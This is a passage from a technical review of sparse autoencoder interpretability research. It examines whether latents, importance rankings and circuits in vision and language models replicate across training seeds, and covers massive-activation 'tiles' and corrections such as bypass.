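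The decoder cosine is only one of three quantities in this formula. The following made-up pairs all have a decoder cosine of 0.98, but only the first has a layer error of at most 0.25.

| How the two latents behave | c | ρ | r | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on almost the same patches, equally strongly | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Equally strong, but often active on different patches | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.63 |
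| Active on almost the same patches, but the second is stronger | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.46 |

A counterpart can also be too broad. Suppose the second latent has the same direction as the first and is active on all the same patches at the same strength, and also on an equal number of other patches. Then r is 1.41, ρ is 0.71 and the layer error is 1, the same as if the second ablation had done nothing. If we start from the broader latent instead, the error is 0.5. The outcome can therefore depend on which dictionary the researcher trained first.

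Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair that looks like this in a very small language model trained on children's stories. Both latents responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method, which divides each latent's activity among possible counterparts, assigned almost 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this share accounted for only 55% of the second latent's activity.

Li also tested an extreme case by copying each SAE and shuffling its encoder weights among the latents. Every latent kept its decoder direction, so every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but the latents now activated on the wrong inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed in any setting.

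Something similar can happen in ordinary training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a feature while the paired encoder weights almost never activate the latent strongly enough for it to be selected over others. Across the two SAEs in that study, a latent's cosine similarity to its target direction had a correlation of 0.66 with how specifically ablating the latent affected the target, so direction accounted for less than half of the variation in specificity.

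### Can a cheaper comparison predict the result?

The output test is slow because every ablation has to run through the later layers. Li compared two shortcuts. The *cosine rule* predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted both thresholds on the development setting. The *layer rule* predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
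|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |

Both rules do well, although the layer 6 numbers overstate how well they work. Only 304 pairs pass there, so a rule that always predicted failure would be wrong only on those pairs. The cosine rule wrongly rejected 53 of them. Most of its mistakes in the other settings were also rejections of good matches.

The layer rule made about as many mistakes as random variation in the images would explain. When Li ran the output test separately on each half of the scoring images, 28, 41 and 46 pairs passed on one half and failed on the other.

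Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, which is normally a reason for caution. But it also beat the cosine rule on the fresh images and on the second sample of latents, where its threshold was fixed beforehand (the layer rule made 33, 32 and 38 mistakes, and the cosine rule made 58, 63 and 63).

Most of the layer rule's accuracy seems to come from comparing when the latents are active. A rule that used only ρ made 41, 57 and 45 mistakes on the fresh images, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the layer rule. A rule that used only r made 1,102, 594 and 328. The pairing procedure had already selected all these pairs for similar directions, so the comparison doesn't show that direction is unimportant.

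The layer rule is also much faster. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it added 0.01 seconds per pair to the work both methods share, while the output test added 1.08 seconds. But a low error at the layer doesn't guarantee a low error at the output. Li retested eight pairs on which the two methods repeatedly disagreed, and one disagreement clearly persisted on new images. That pair, mentioned earlier, had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, with only one layer after the ablated one.

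### Can several latents replace a missing one?

If the second SAE has split a latent into several parts, no single counterpart will reproduce its effect, but the parts together might. Li tried two ways of combining latents into a replacement. Greedy selection selects at most eight latents from the second SAE, one at a time, choosing whichever brings their total contribution closest to the original latent's. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the second SAE.

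| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs: single counterpart passes | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| All pairs: greedy selection passes | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| All pairs: ridge regression passes | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Weak matches: greedy selection passes | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak matches: ridge regression passes | 2 | 4 | 11 |

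Neither method worked for more than a few of the weak matches, the pairs with at least one cosine below the 0.7 threshold. For 86% to 95% of these pairs, greedy selection added no latents because none brought the total closer to the original.

The layer error helps explain this. Using no latent gives an error of 1, so adding one reduces the error only if 1 + r² − 2rcρ is below 1, that is, if r < 2cρ. A latent with a decoder cosine of 0.5 and a co-activation of 0.4 therefore helps only if its coefficients are less than 0.4 times as large overall as the original's. The empty selections suggest that most weak matches are not cases where the second SAE has neatly split a latent.

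Ridge regression can shrink a latent that is too strong, but it has to use the same weight on every input, so it may be unable to replace a latent exactly even when the two dictionaries cover the same subspace. In the earlier example of two dictionaries rotated by 30 degrees, no fixed weights on the second dictionary's contributions reproduce that of the first dictionary's first latent. Equal weights give a multiple of the whole activation, and unequal weights mix its two entries.

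### Latents that carry over to every seed

A latent that passes with one new seed usually passes with the others. Of the 640 sampled latents, 50 at layer 6 of DINOv2, 211 in SigLIP and 368 at half width passed with their counterparts in all four other SAEs. If every latent in a setting had the same chance of passing and results were independent across seeds, we would expect about 0, 19 and 153.

These latents also account for most of the passes: 200 of the 304 at layer 6, 844 of 1,057 in SigLIP and 1,472 of 1,790 at half width. As with the reappearance of latents in GPT-2, the average combines two groups with different rates, so a pass rate of 41% mostly reflects how many latents belong to the reproducible group.

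At layer 6, these latents reconstructed more of the layer's variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size on each of the five SAEs. In SigLIP, they did so on four of five. At half width, where they made up more than half of the sample, they did so on only one.

Cosines are quite good at finding the most reproducible latents without any ablations, even though a threshold of 0.7 lets many failures through. Li ranked the latents in each SAE by their lowest decoder or encoder cosine with their counterparts across the four other seeds, and took as many from the top as had passed the ablation test with every seed. The two sets never differed by more than three latents.

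### How far Li's results reach

Li trained small SAEs on 4,000 photographs, which give about a million vectors for DINOv2, and went over them about 80 times. SAEs for language models often have tens of thousands of latents or more and are trained on billions of tokens. Longer training tends to raise the overlap between seeds, but greater width often lowers it, so we can't say whether a larger experiment would give higher or lower pass rates. Li also used only ReLU SAEs, which shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did in Paulo and Belrose's comparison.

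The results also apply only to ablation. An ablation changes a vector only where the latent is active, so its effect depends on the encoder. Steering often adds the same direction to every vector, which doesn't involve the encoder. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.98 that are active on different patches would fail the output test, but adding their directions at equal strength would change the activations in almost the same way. A steering result could therefore replicate even when the output test fails.

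Li committed to three comparisons before measuring the three settings. The only clear positive result was that real matches pass more often than the random-decoder and Gaussian controls. Li also tested whether the output test agrees with itself across images more than it agrees with the cosine rule, by a set margin. The difference reached that margin in one setting, by a single pair, and in none on the fresh images.

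The third comparison was meant to use the photographs' object labels to check whether latents that pass also keep their meaning. Li couldn't carry it out because more than nine in ten of the sampled latents did not correspond to any labelled object. We therefore know that some ablations carry over, but not whether researchers' descriptions of the latents do. Li added both the shuffled matches and the layer rule after seeing the main results.

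### A similar test on a language model

In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-2 as part of a study of how far researchers can compress stored activations without harming SAE training. The TopK SAEs had 12,288 latents and k = 32, and were trained on layer 6. From one SAE, Yeung sampled 300 latents that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, and paired each with the latent in a retrained SAE whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

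Yeung then removed each latent at the 32 places in held-out text where it was most active, recorded how the log-probabilities of the next token changed, and did the same with its counterpart at those places. Yeung counted the two as having the same effect if the cosine between the changes was above 0.9.

With the first new seed, 22.7% of the latents had a counterpart with the same effect, and with the second, 23.3% did. Many of the other latents had a counterpart with a partly similar effect, since the median cosine was 0.75 for the first seed and 0.73 for the second.

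Latents with highly correlated activity did not always have the same effect, and neither did strong matches in Li's experiment. Only 59% of the pairs with a correlation above 0.9 had the same effect. Some less correlated pairs also had the same effect. By Yeung's figures, they made up 53 of the 138 pairs that did, each with a correlation of 0.9 or less. One possible reason is that Yeung compared effects only where the first latent was most active. Two latents can agree there and still differ elsewhere, which lowers their correlation.

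For the same reason, we can't compare the 23% directly with Li's pass rates. A counterpart can pass Yeung's test even if it is also active in other places, and regardless of the size of its effect. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 would pass Li's test only if the second effect were between about 0.65 and 1.14 times as large as the first. But Yeung's test is slightly stricter about the direction of the effect, because Li's bound allows a cosine as low as 0.87.

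Yeung also retrained the SAE with the same seed on slightly altered data, in which about 15,000 of the 15 billion stored numbers changed by the smallest amount the number format allows. Only 79.7% of the sampled latents had a counterpart with the same effect, compared with 100% after retraining on identical data. Latents can therefore be lost even without a new seed, because training can amplify almost any small difference. Changing the seed had a much larger effect, leaving 77% of the sampled latents without such a counterpart, compared with about 20% for the altered data.

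The 23% figure probably also depends on how long the SAEs were trained. Training them ten times as long raised the share of latents whose activity correlated above 0.9 with a counterpart's from 23.0% to 42.3%. The share with the same effect may have risen too, but Yeung did not repeat the ablations on those SAEs.

Yeung had slightly more success than Li at rebuilding lost latents, but the task was easier because it required matching only a latent's activity, not its direction as well. Yeung tried to predict each lost latent's activity from that of its four most strongly correlated counterparts. This recovered 13.5% of the latents lost to a new seed, while using four random latents recovered almost none.

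This kind of prediction would succeed in the example of the rotated dictionaries, because each coefficient is a weighted sum of the two coefficients in the other dictionary. Simple rotations among a few latents therefore can't explain most of the losses in GPT-2. As a group, the lost latents still spanned much the same subspace in both dictionaries, so the mixing may involve many latents.

### Other ablation experiments

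Few other studies ablate both a latent and its counterpart from another seed and compare the effects. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that evaluates ways of matching latents across seeds by their ablation effects and by substituting one for the other, but they don't give its results. Their own masking experiment, described earlier, compared groups of latents within one dictionary, so it can't show whether a particular latent has a counterpart that has the same function.

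Two other studies compare ablations across dictionaries but not across seeds. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single token in six language models, using three families of SAEs. A token's latent could be necessary in one family and redundant in another. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examined whether a ranking of latents by ablation effect would stay the same in a different dictionary, but all six of its SAEs for Gemma 2 2B shared a seed. The design required the latent at each index to mean the same thing in every SAE, which would not be true of SAEs trained from different seeds.

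A latent can recur across seeds without mattering to the behavior being studied, so researchers have to show separately that the model uses it for that behavior. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied a language model before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. They used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, to find latents specific to one of the two versions. These latents recurred across seeds, but in 100 paired trials, the effect of ablating them was not detectably more specific to the task than that of a random ablation of the same size.

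## Circuit analyses and the ranking of important latents

In the paired ablation experiments, researchers took a latent from one dictionary and measured what its counterpart does. In a circuit analysis, researchers first score thousands of latents by their effect on the model's output and keep those with the highest scores. A new seed can therefore change a circuit either because a latent has no counterpart or because its counterpart scores too low to be kept.

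In several language models, the latents ranked most important are far less likely than randomly chosen ones to recur when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed. Researchers know the cause and have remedies that work in most of the models tested. Almost no studies have tested whether whole circuits survive retraining.

### Building a circuit from latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out a widely used version of the method in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For subject-verb agreement, it works roughly like this:

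1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number that captures the behavior, such as how strongly the model prefers "has" to "have".
2. Use SAEs at several places in the model to rewrite its activations as latents, and keep whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct as separate error terms.
3. Estimate how much the number would change if each latent had the coefficient it has on the other prompt.
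4. Average the estimates over all pairs and keep the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold.
5. Estimate how much of each latent's effect passes through each later latent, and keep the strongest connections.

Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so the third step uses gradients:

effect ≈ gradient × (coefficient on the other prompt − coefficient on this prompt)

If a latent has a coefficient of 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2. When there is no second prompt, zero is used as the second coefficient, which estimates the effect of ablating the latent.

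Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to edit a classifier that was meant to detect people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. A person looked through the latents in its circuit, picked out those related to gender, and ablated them. In an analysis like this, the person sees only the latents that were selected for the circuit.

A circuit is harder to replicate exactly than a single latent, because a connection can recur only if the latents at both ends do. If each latent had a 90% chance of recurring, independently of the others, a connection would have at most an 81% chance, and a chain of five latents at most 59%. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents recurred for Pythia 160M. At that rate, a chain of five would have at most about a 1% chance. The chances for circuits would be higher if important latents recur more often than average.

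### Masking random groups of latents

In the masking experiment mentioned earlier, Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurring latents tend to matter more. In GPT-2, they compared stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, with unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5%. They drew N stable latents and 4N unstable latents at random, set each group's coefficients to zero, and repeated this ten times for each value of N.

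The two measurements were how much of the variance in the activations the remaining latents still explained, and how much worse the model predicted the next token when its activations were replaced with the reconstruction from those latents.

The experiment masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A ratio of about 2.4 would have made up for that difference, so the ratio of 4 gave the unstable latents a better chance of showing an effect. Masking them still reduced the explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on predictions, while masking far fewer stable latents did much more damage to both.

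Stable latents as a group therefore carry most of the information that the reconstruction and the model's predictions depend on. But a random sample provides little evidence about the few unstable latents with the largest effects, which a ranking would select.

### The fifty most important latents

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the highest-ranked latents. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five seeds per model. They ran each model on the SAE's reconstruction, set one latent at a time to zero, and ranked the latents by how much this increased the next-token loss. They counted latents as shared using the usual decoder cosine threshold of 0.7.

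In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the five most affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. The table gives the percentage of latents with a match.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
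| GPT-2 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-70M | 30.0 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 47.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 22.5 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 63.8 | 49.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.0 | 6.0 | 52.8 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20.0 | 4.0 | 55.5 | 71.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 39.5 | 63.2 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 58.1 |

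The tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, had only two seeds. They shared 38% of the top 50 and 56% of the whole dictionary.

The problem affects only the top of the list. In GPT-2, the figures for the top 50 and top 150 imply that about 66% of the latents ranked 51st to 150th have a match, well above the dictionary's average. For the top 300 latents, the match rate is above the dictionary's average in every model in the table.

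The choice of text for the ranking doesn't explain the low figures. Delisle and Tan resampled their 75 articles and reranked the latents 1,000 times. The 95% interval was 5.5% to 5.5% for GPT-2's top 50 and 36.5% to 46.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Requiring one-to-one matches between latents also made almost no difference in GPT-2.

### Why the top latents fail to recur

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to *massive activations*, extremely large values that appear in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. Early feedforward layers write these values, and later attention heads direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them. The effect on the ranking comes about in five steps:

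1. The few tokens with massive activations lie far from all the others, in nearly the same direction. That direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models.
2. SAE training minimises squared error, so the SAE has to reconstruct PC1 very accurately.
3. A TopK SAE can do this with one latent that points along PC1, or with many latents that each point only partly along it. The objective favors neither, because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their coefficients are.
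4. If the SAE uses many latents, the parts of their directions that lie outside PC1 have to cancel. Many different sets of directions do this equally well, so each seed can end up with its own.
5. Ablating one of these latents leaves the others' outside parts without anything to cancel them. The result is a large error, which puts the latent near the top of the ranking.

A small example shows how severe the last step can be. Suppose PC1 is the first entry of a three-entry activation, and the activation at some token is (56, 0, 0). One dictionary has the directions (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0). With coefficients of 100 each, they contribute (28, 96, 0) and (28, −96, 0), which add up to (56, 0, 0). Another dictionary has the directions (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0.28, 0, −0.96), and gives the same reconstruction with the same coefficients. The cosine between any latent in the first dictionary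 and any latent in the second is below 0.08.

| Ablated in the first dictionary | What remains | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither latent | (56, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The first latent | (28, −96, 0) | 10,000 |
| Both latents | (0, 0, 0) | 3,136 |

Removing only one of the two latents does about three times as much damage as removing both. Each would therefore get a very high importance score based on single ablations, although most of that damage comes from how this particular dictionary splits PC1.

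Delisle and Tan call the latents in real dictionaries that jointly rebuild PC1 *tiles*. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents that are ever active. At most 2.6% of the tiles have a match in another run. Most point largely away from PC1, like the directions in the example. The few latents that point almost exactly along PC1 recur in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries have none. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B point at least partly along PC1.

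Delisle and Tan tested the cancellation step by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still produced 98% of the original damage in GPT-2, 88% in Pythia-1.4B and 92% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It produced only 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss of PC1 itself probably matters more in that model.

Another result, from GPT-2, resembles the last two rows of the example. When the top 50 latents were ablated one at a time, the separate increases in loss summed to 4.83 nats per token. Ablating a broader group of 455 latents together, all pointing partly along PC1, increased the loss by only 2.39 nats per token.

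PC1's share of the variance also predicts which models have the problem. Across the ten models, it has a correlation of −0.93 with the share of top-50 latents that have a match. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 have a match without any correction. But PC1's share doesn't fully explain the differences between models. It is about 97% in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, yet 39.5% of Llama's top 50 have a match, compared with 5.5% of GPT-2's. Llama's tiles are active almost only on the special token that marks the start of a text, and they account for less of the total importance than GPT-2's do.

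PC1 also makes the usual measure of reconstruction misleading. If PC1 accounts for a fraction w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the overall fraction of unexplained variance is about (1 − w) times the fraction unexplained outside PC1. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1. High explained variance is therefore not evidence that a model is free of the problem.

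### Differences between types of SAE

If the problem arises because TopK doesn't penalize large coefficients, a penalty on their size should reduce it. In the example, the two tiles need coefficients that add up to 200, while a single latent along PC1 would need a coefficient of only 56. An L1 penalty would therefore favor the single latent.

Delisle and Tan compared five types of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of tokens rather than for each token, and JumpReLU keeps the scores above a threshold. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 latents that have a match in another run. They ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest average squared coefficients for this comparison, so some TopK figures differ from those above.

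| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
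| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

The ReLU SAE reached at least 95% in every model. It is the only type here that directly penalises the coefficients used in the reconstruction. A gated SAE's sparsity penalty acts on the scores that decide whether a latent is active and doesn't constrain the parameters that only set its strength.

An experiment on GPT-2 suggests that this is what matters. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the coefficients of a gated SAE and let the penalty update only the parameters that set a latent's strength. The share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 11% to 89%. When the penalty could act only through the shared encoder weights, the share stayed at 10%. Gated SAEs can also be sensitive to small changes in the usual penalty. In Pythia-6.9B, raising it from 7 to 8 increased the share from 15% to 77%.

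### Correcting the ranking

A researcher who is willing to retrain the SAE can remove PC1 from the activations it learns to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan's method, *bypass*, subtracts the PC1 component from every activation, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the models where the top 50 latents had recurred less often than average, bypass raised the share of them with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

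A researcher with a finished SAE can instead exclude every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 before ranking the rest. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents and works about as well. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of the top 50 latents that have a match.

| Model | PC1's share of the variance (%) | Original ranking | PC1-aligned latents excluded | SAE retrained with bypass |
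|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

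Excluding latents from the ranking does not change the dictionary. Bypass raised the share of all latents that had a match from 48% to 61% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but in the other models in the table the share changed by less than five percentage points, with a slight drop in GPT-2. Both methods therefore work mainly by changing which latents rank highest.

The newly selected latents also have smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, ablating one of the top 50 raised loss by an average of 0.097 nats before the exclusion and 0.013 after it. This drop is expected if broken cancellation had inflated the original scores. But both models do depend on PC1 itself. Replacing it with its average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. A circuit that leaves out the tiles should therefore still include PC1 as a separate component, as bypass does.

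Another option is to add an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE. On GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1% each. The number of latents that point partly along PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, but the share of them with a match also rose, from 3% to 72%.

However, the strength of the penalty must be chosen carefully. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, a penalty of the same nominal strength left only 53 latents in use, and the SAE reconstructed almost nothing outside PC1.

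Changing how the ranking is computed is sometimes enough. Leaving the first token out of the loss raised the share in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. This probably works only in models where the massive activations are mostly at the first token. Without that token, PC1's share of the variance falls to about 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stays at 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

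Delisle and Tan also tried an ablation that replaced an active latent's coefficient with a value drawn from its activity elsewhere, instead of with zero. With this ablation, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents had a match, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Whether a ranking looks reproducible can therefore depend on the kind of ablation used to produce it.

### Rankings based on gradients

Gradient scores take less compute than ablations, and methods such as that of Marks and colleagues rely on them. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by coefficient times gradient, the share of the top 50 with a match fell from 87% to 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B, from 92% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B, and from 39.5% to 17% in Llama-3.1-8B.

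Bypass helped less with these scores in the Gemma models, raising the figures to 63% and 46.5%. It worked better with *integrated gradients*, which add up the gradient's effect at many points between zero and the actual coefficient. With that score, bypass raised the share from 34% to 86.5% in Gemma-2-2B and from 31% to 88% in Gemma-2-9B. However, some calculations for the larger model failed Delisle and Tan's accuracy checks.

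These scores compare each latent's coefficient with zero. Circuits based on pairs of prompts compare the coefficients on the two prompts instead, so they may be less affected by massive activations at the first token. In the language models discussed here, later words can't affect the activation at the first token, so if both prompts start with "The", every latent has the same coefficient there in both, and its estimated effect is zero. This wouldn't help with massive activations at later tokens, which Pythia and Qwen also have, or with analyses that don't use a second prompt.

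### How both results can be true

The masking experiment suggests that latents that recur matter more, while the top-50 rankings suggest the opposite, mainly because the two involve different sets of latents. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, roughly 1,600 of 3,000 latents have no match in another run, and only about 65 latents are tiles. The 50 most important latents include about 47 tiles, whereas a random sample of 50 unmatched latents would contain about two.

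Delisle and Tan found a weak positive rank correlation between importance and recurrence over all latents, between +0.11 and +0.19 in every model. A few dozen tiles can fill almost the entire top 50 while barely affecting a correlation over thousands of latents.

PC1 may also have been less dominant in the data that Gerasimov and colleagues used. Their GPT-2 SAEs explain 89% of the variance, compared with 99.6% for Delisle and Tan's, which explain that much only because PC1 is included. Outside PC1, Delisle and Tan's explain about 86%. Longer passages could make PC1 less dominant, because first tokens make up a smaller share of them. In data from Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens and 33% with passages of 2,049 tokens. A less dominant PC1 would also help explain why masking many unstable latents at once did so little damage, since a large random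 sample would otherwise have included some tiles and broken their cancellation.

The ranking result matters more for circuit work because researchers choose latents from the top of a list. A high score is good evidence that a latent will recur, but only if they have first dealt with PC1.

### How circuits vary with the examples

Circuits can also change when the SAE stays the same. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) used public SAEs to build circuits for steering Gemma-2-2B. They connected latents at successive SAE layers if both were active on the same prompt and their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.1. They kept the 30 connections that best distinguished prompts showing the target behavior from contrasting prompts. At each layer, they averaged the directions of the latents in those connections into a steering vector.

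They repeated the procedure with two random draws of prompts and measured the overlap between the two circuits (the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one).

| | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in connections | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap in latents | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Each circuit has 30 connections, so these overlaps mean that 26 are shared for toxic text and 22 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The steering vectors were much more similar across the two draws than the circuits were, because each vector is an average over many latents and losing a few hardly changes it. The reduction in the target behavior was also nearly the same for both draws.

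The overlap was lower when Saadatinia and colleagues compared the new circuits with their original one. It averaged 0.43 for toxic text and 0.22 for sycophancy, or about 18 and 11 shared connections. Stable steering vectors are therefore weak evidence that the underlying circuit is stable. These experiments also don't test the effect of a new dictionary, since both draws used the same SAEs.

Circuits also vary when no SAE is involved. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits made of the model's own attention heads and feedforward layers. These circuits have no dictionary seed, so any variation comes from the data or the method. For each of three tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and reran the circuit search each time. The average overlap between two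 circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

Part of this variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 exactly, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used the usual gradient estimate, which adds noise, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The method's settings also mattered, even with the data fixed. In a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only 3 in common. The circuits' outputs disagreed with the full model's on similar shares of prompts, 20% and 19%. So two circuits can match the model about equally well but share few connections, just as two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations with different latents.

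Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated two of these sources of variation. They reduced the variation between samples by scoring connections differently. Their method weights the gradient at each step between two prompts by how much the activation changes during that step, whereas integrated gradients give every step the same weight. Across several models and tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped as much as before or more.

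Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, which suggests that the model handles the templates with different components. The higher overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing may be partly due to averaging, since they derived each circuit from many prompts.

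A test of the dictionary seed should therefore keep the prompts, templates and scoring method fixed. Otherwise, a change in the circuit could come from any of the sources in this table.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | The SAEs | Overlap in connections of 0.58 to 0.77 (Saadatinia and colleagues) |
| The sample of prompts | The model, with no SAE | Average overlap of 0.56 (Méloux and colleagues) |
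| The sentence template | The model and task, with no SAE | Almost no overlap between two groups of templates (Wu and colleagues) |
| The SAE's seed | The text used for the ranking | 4% to 92% of the top 50 latents have a match (Delisle and Tan) |

### Circuits recomputed with a new dictionary

Hardly any published work repeats a whole circuit analysis with a retrained SAE and compares the resulting graphs. The same is true of transcoders, which researchers often use for attribution graphs. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a feedforward layer computes. We therefore don't know how often a published circuit would reappear after retraining, either with the same latents or with different latents that support the same explanation.

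Li's transfer of attribution graphs between SAEs comes close to repeating the analysis with a second SAE, but Li looked up counterparts for latents already selected with the first. A fresh analysis with the second SAE might find other latents that support the same conclusion, or it might support a different one.

Delisle and Tan repeated more of the process in an experiment on subject-verb agreement. For each of three seeds, they ranked the latents on general text, took the top 50, and chose the five that most changed the model's preference between "is" and "are". They then copied those latents' coefficients from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. They counted the edit as a success if the model switched verbs, but didn't switch when the coefficients came from a sentence in which only another noun had changed.

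| Success rate with each of three seeds (%) | Original ranking | PC1-aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 18, 3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0, 0, 0 | 34, 32, 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64, 64, 66 | 65, 64, 66 |

With the original ranking, no edit to the selected latents changed the verb in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with any of the three seeds. Tiles had displaced the useful latents from the top 50 every time. Repeating the analysis with new seeds couldn't reveal this error because every dictionary shared it, and a researcher could have taken the agreement between seeds as confirmation that the important latents have nothing to do with the verb.

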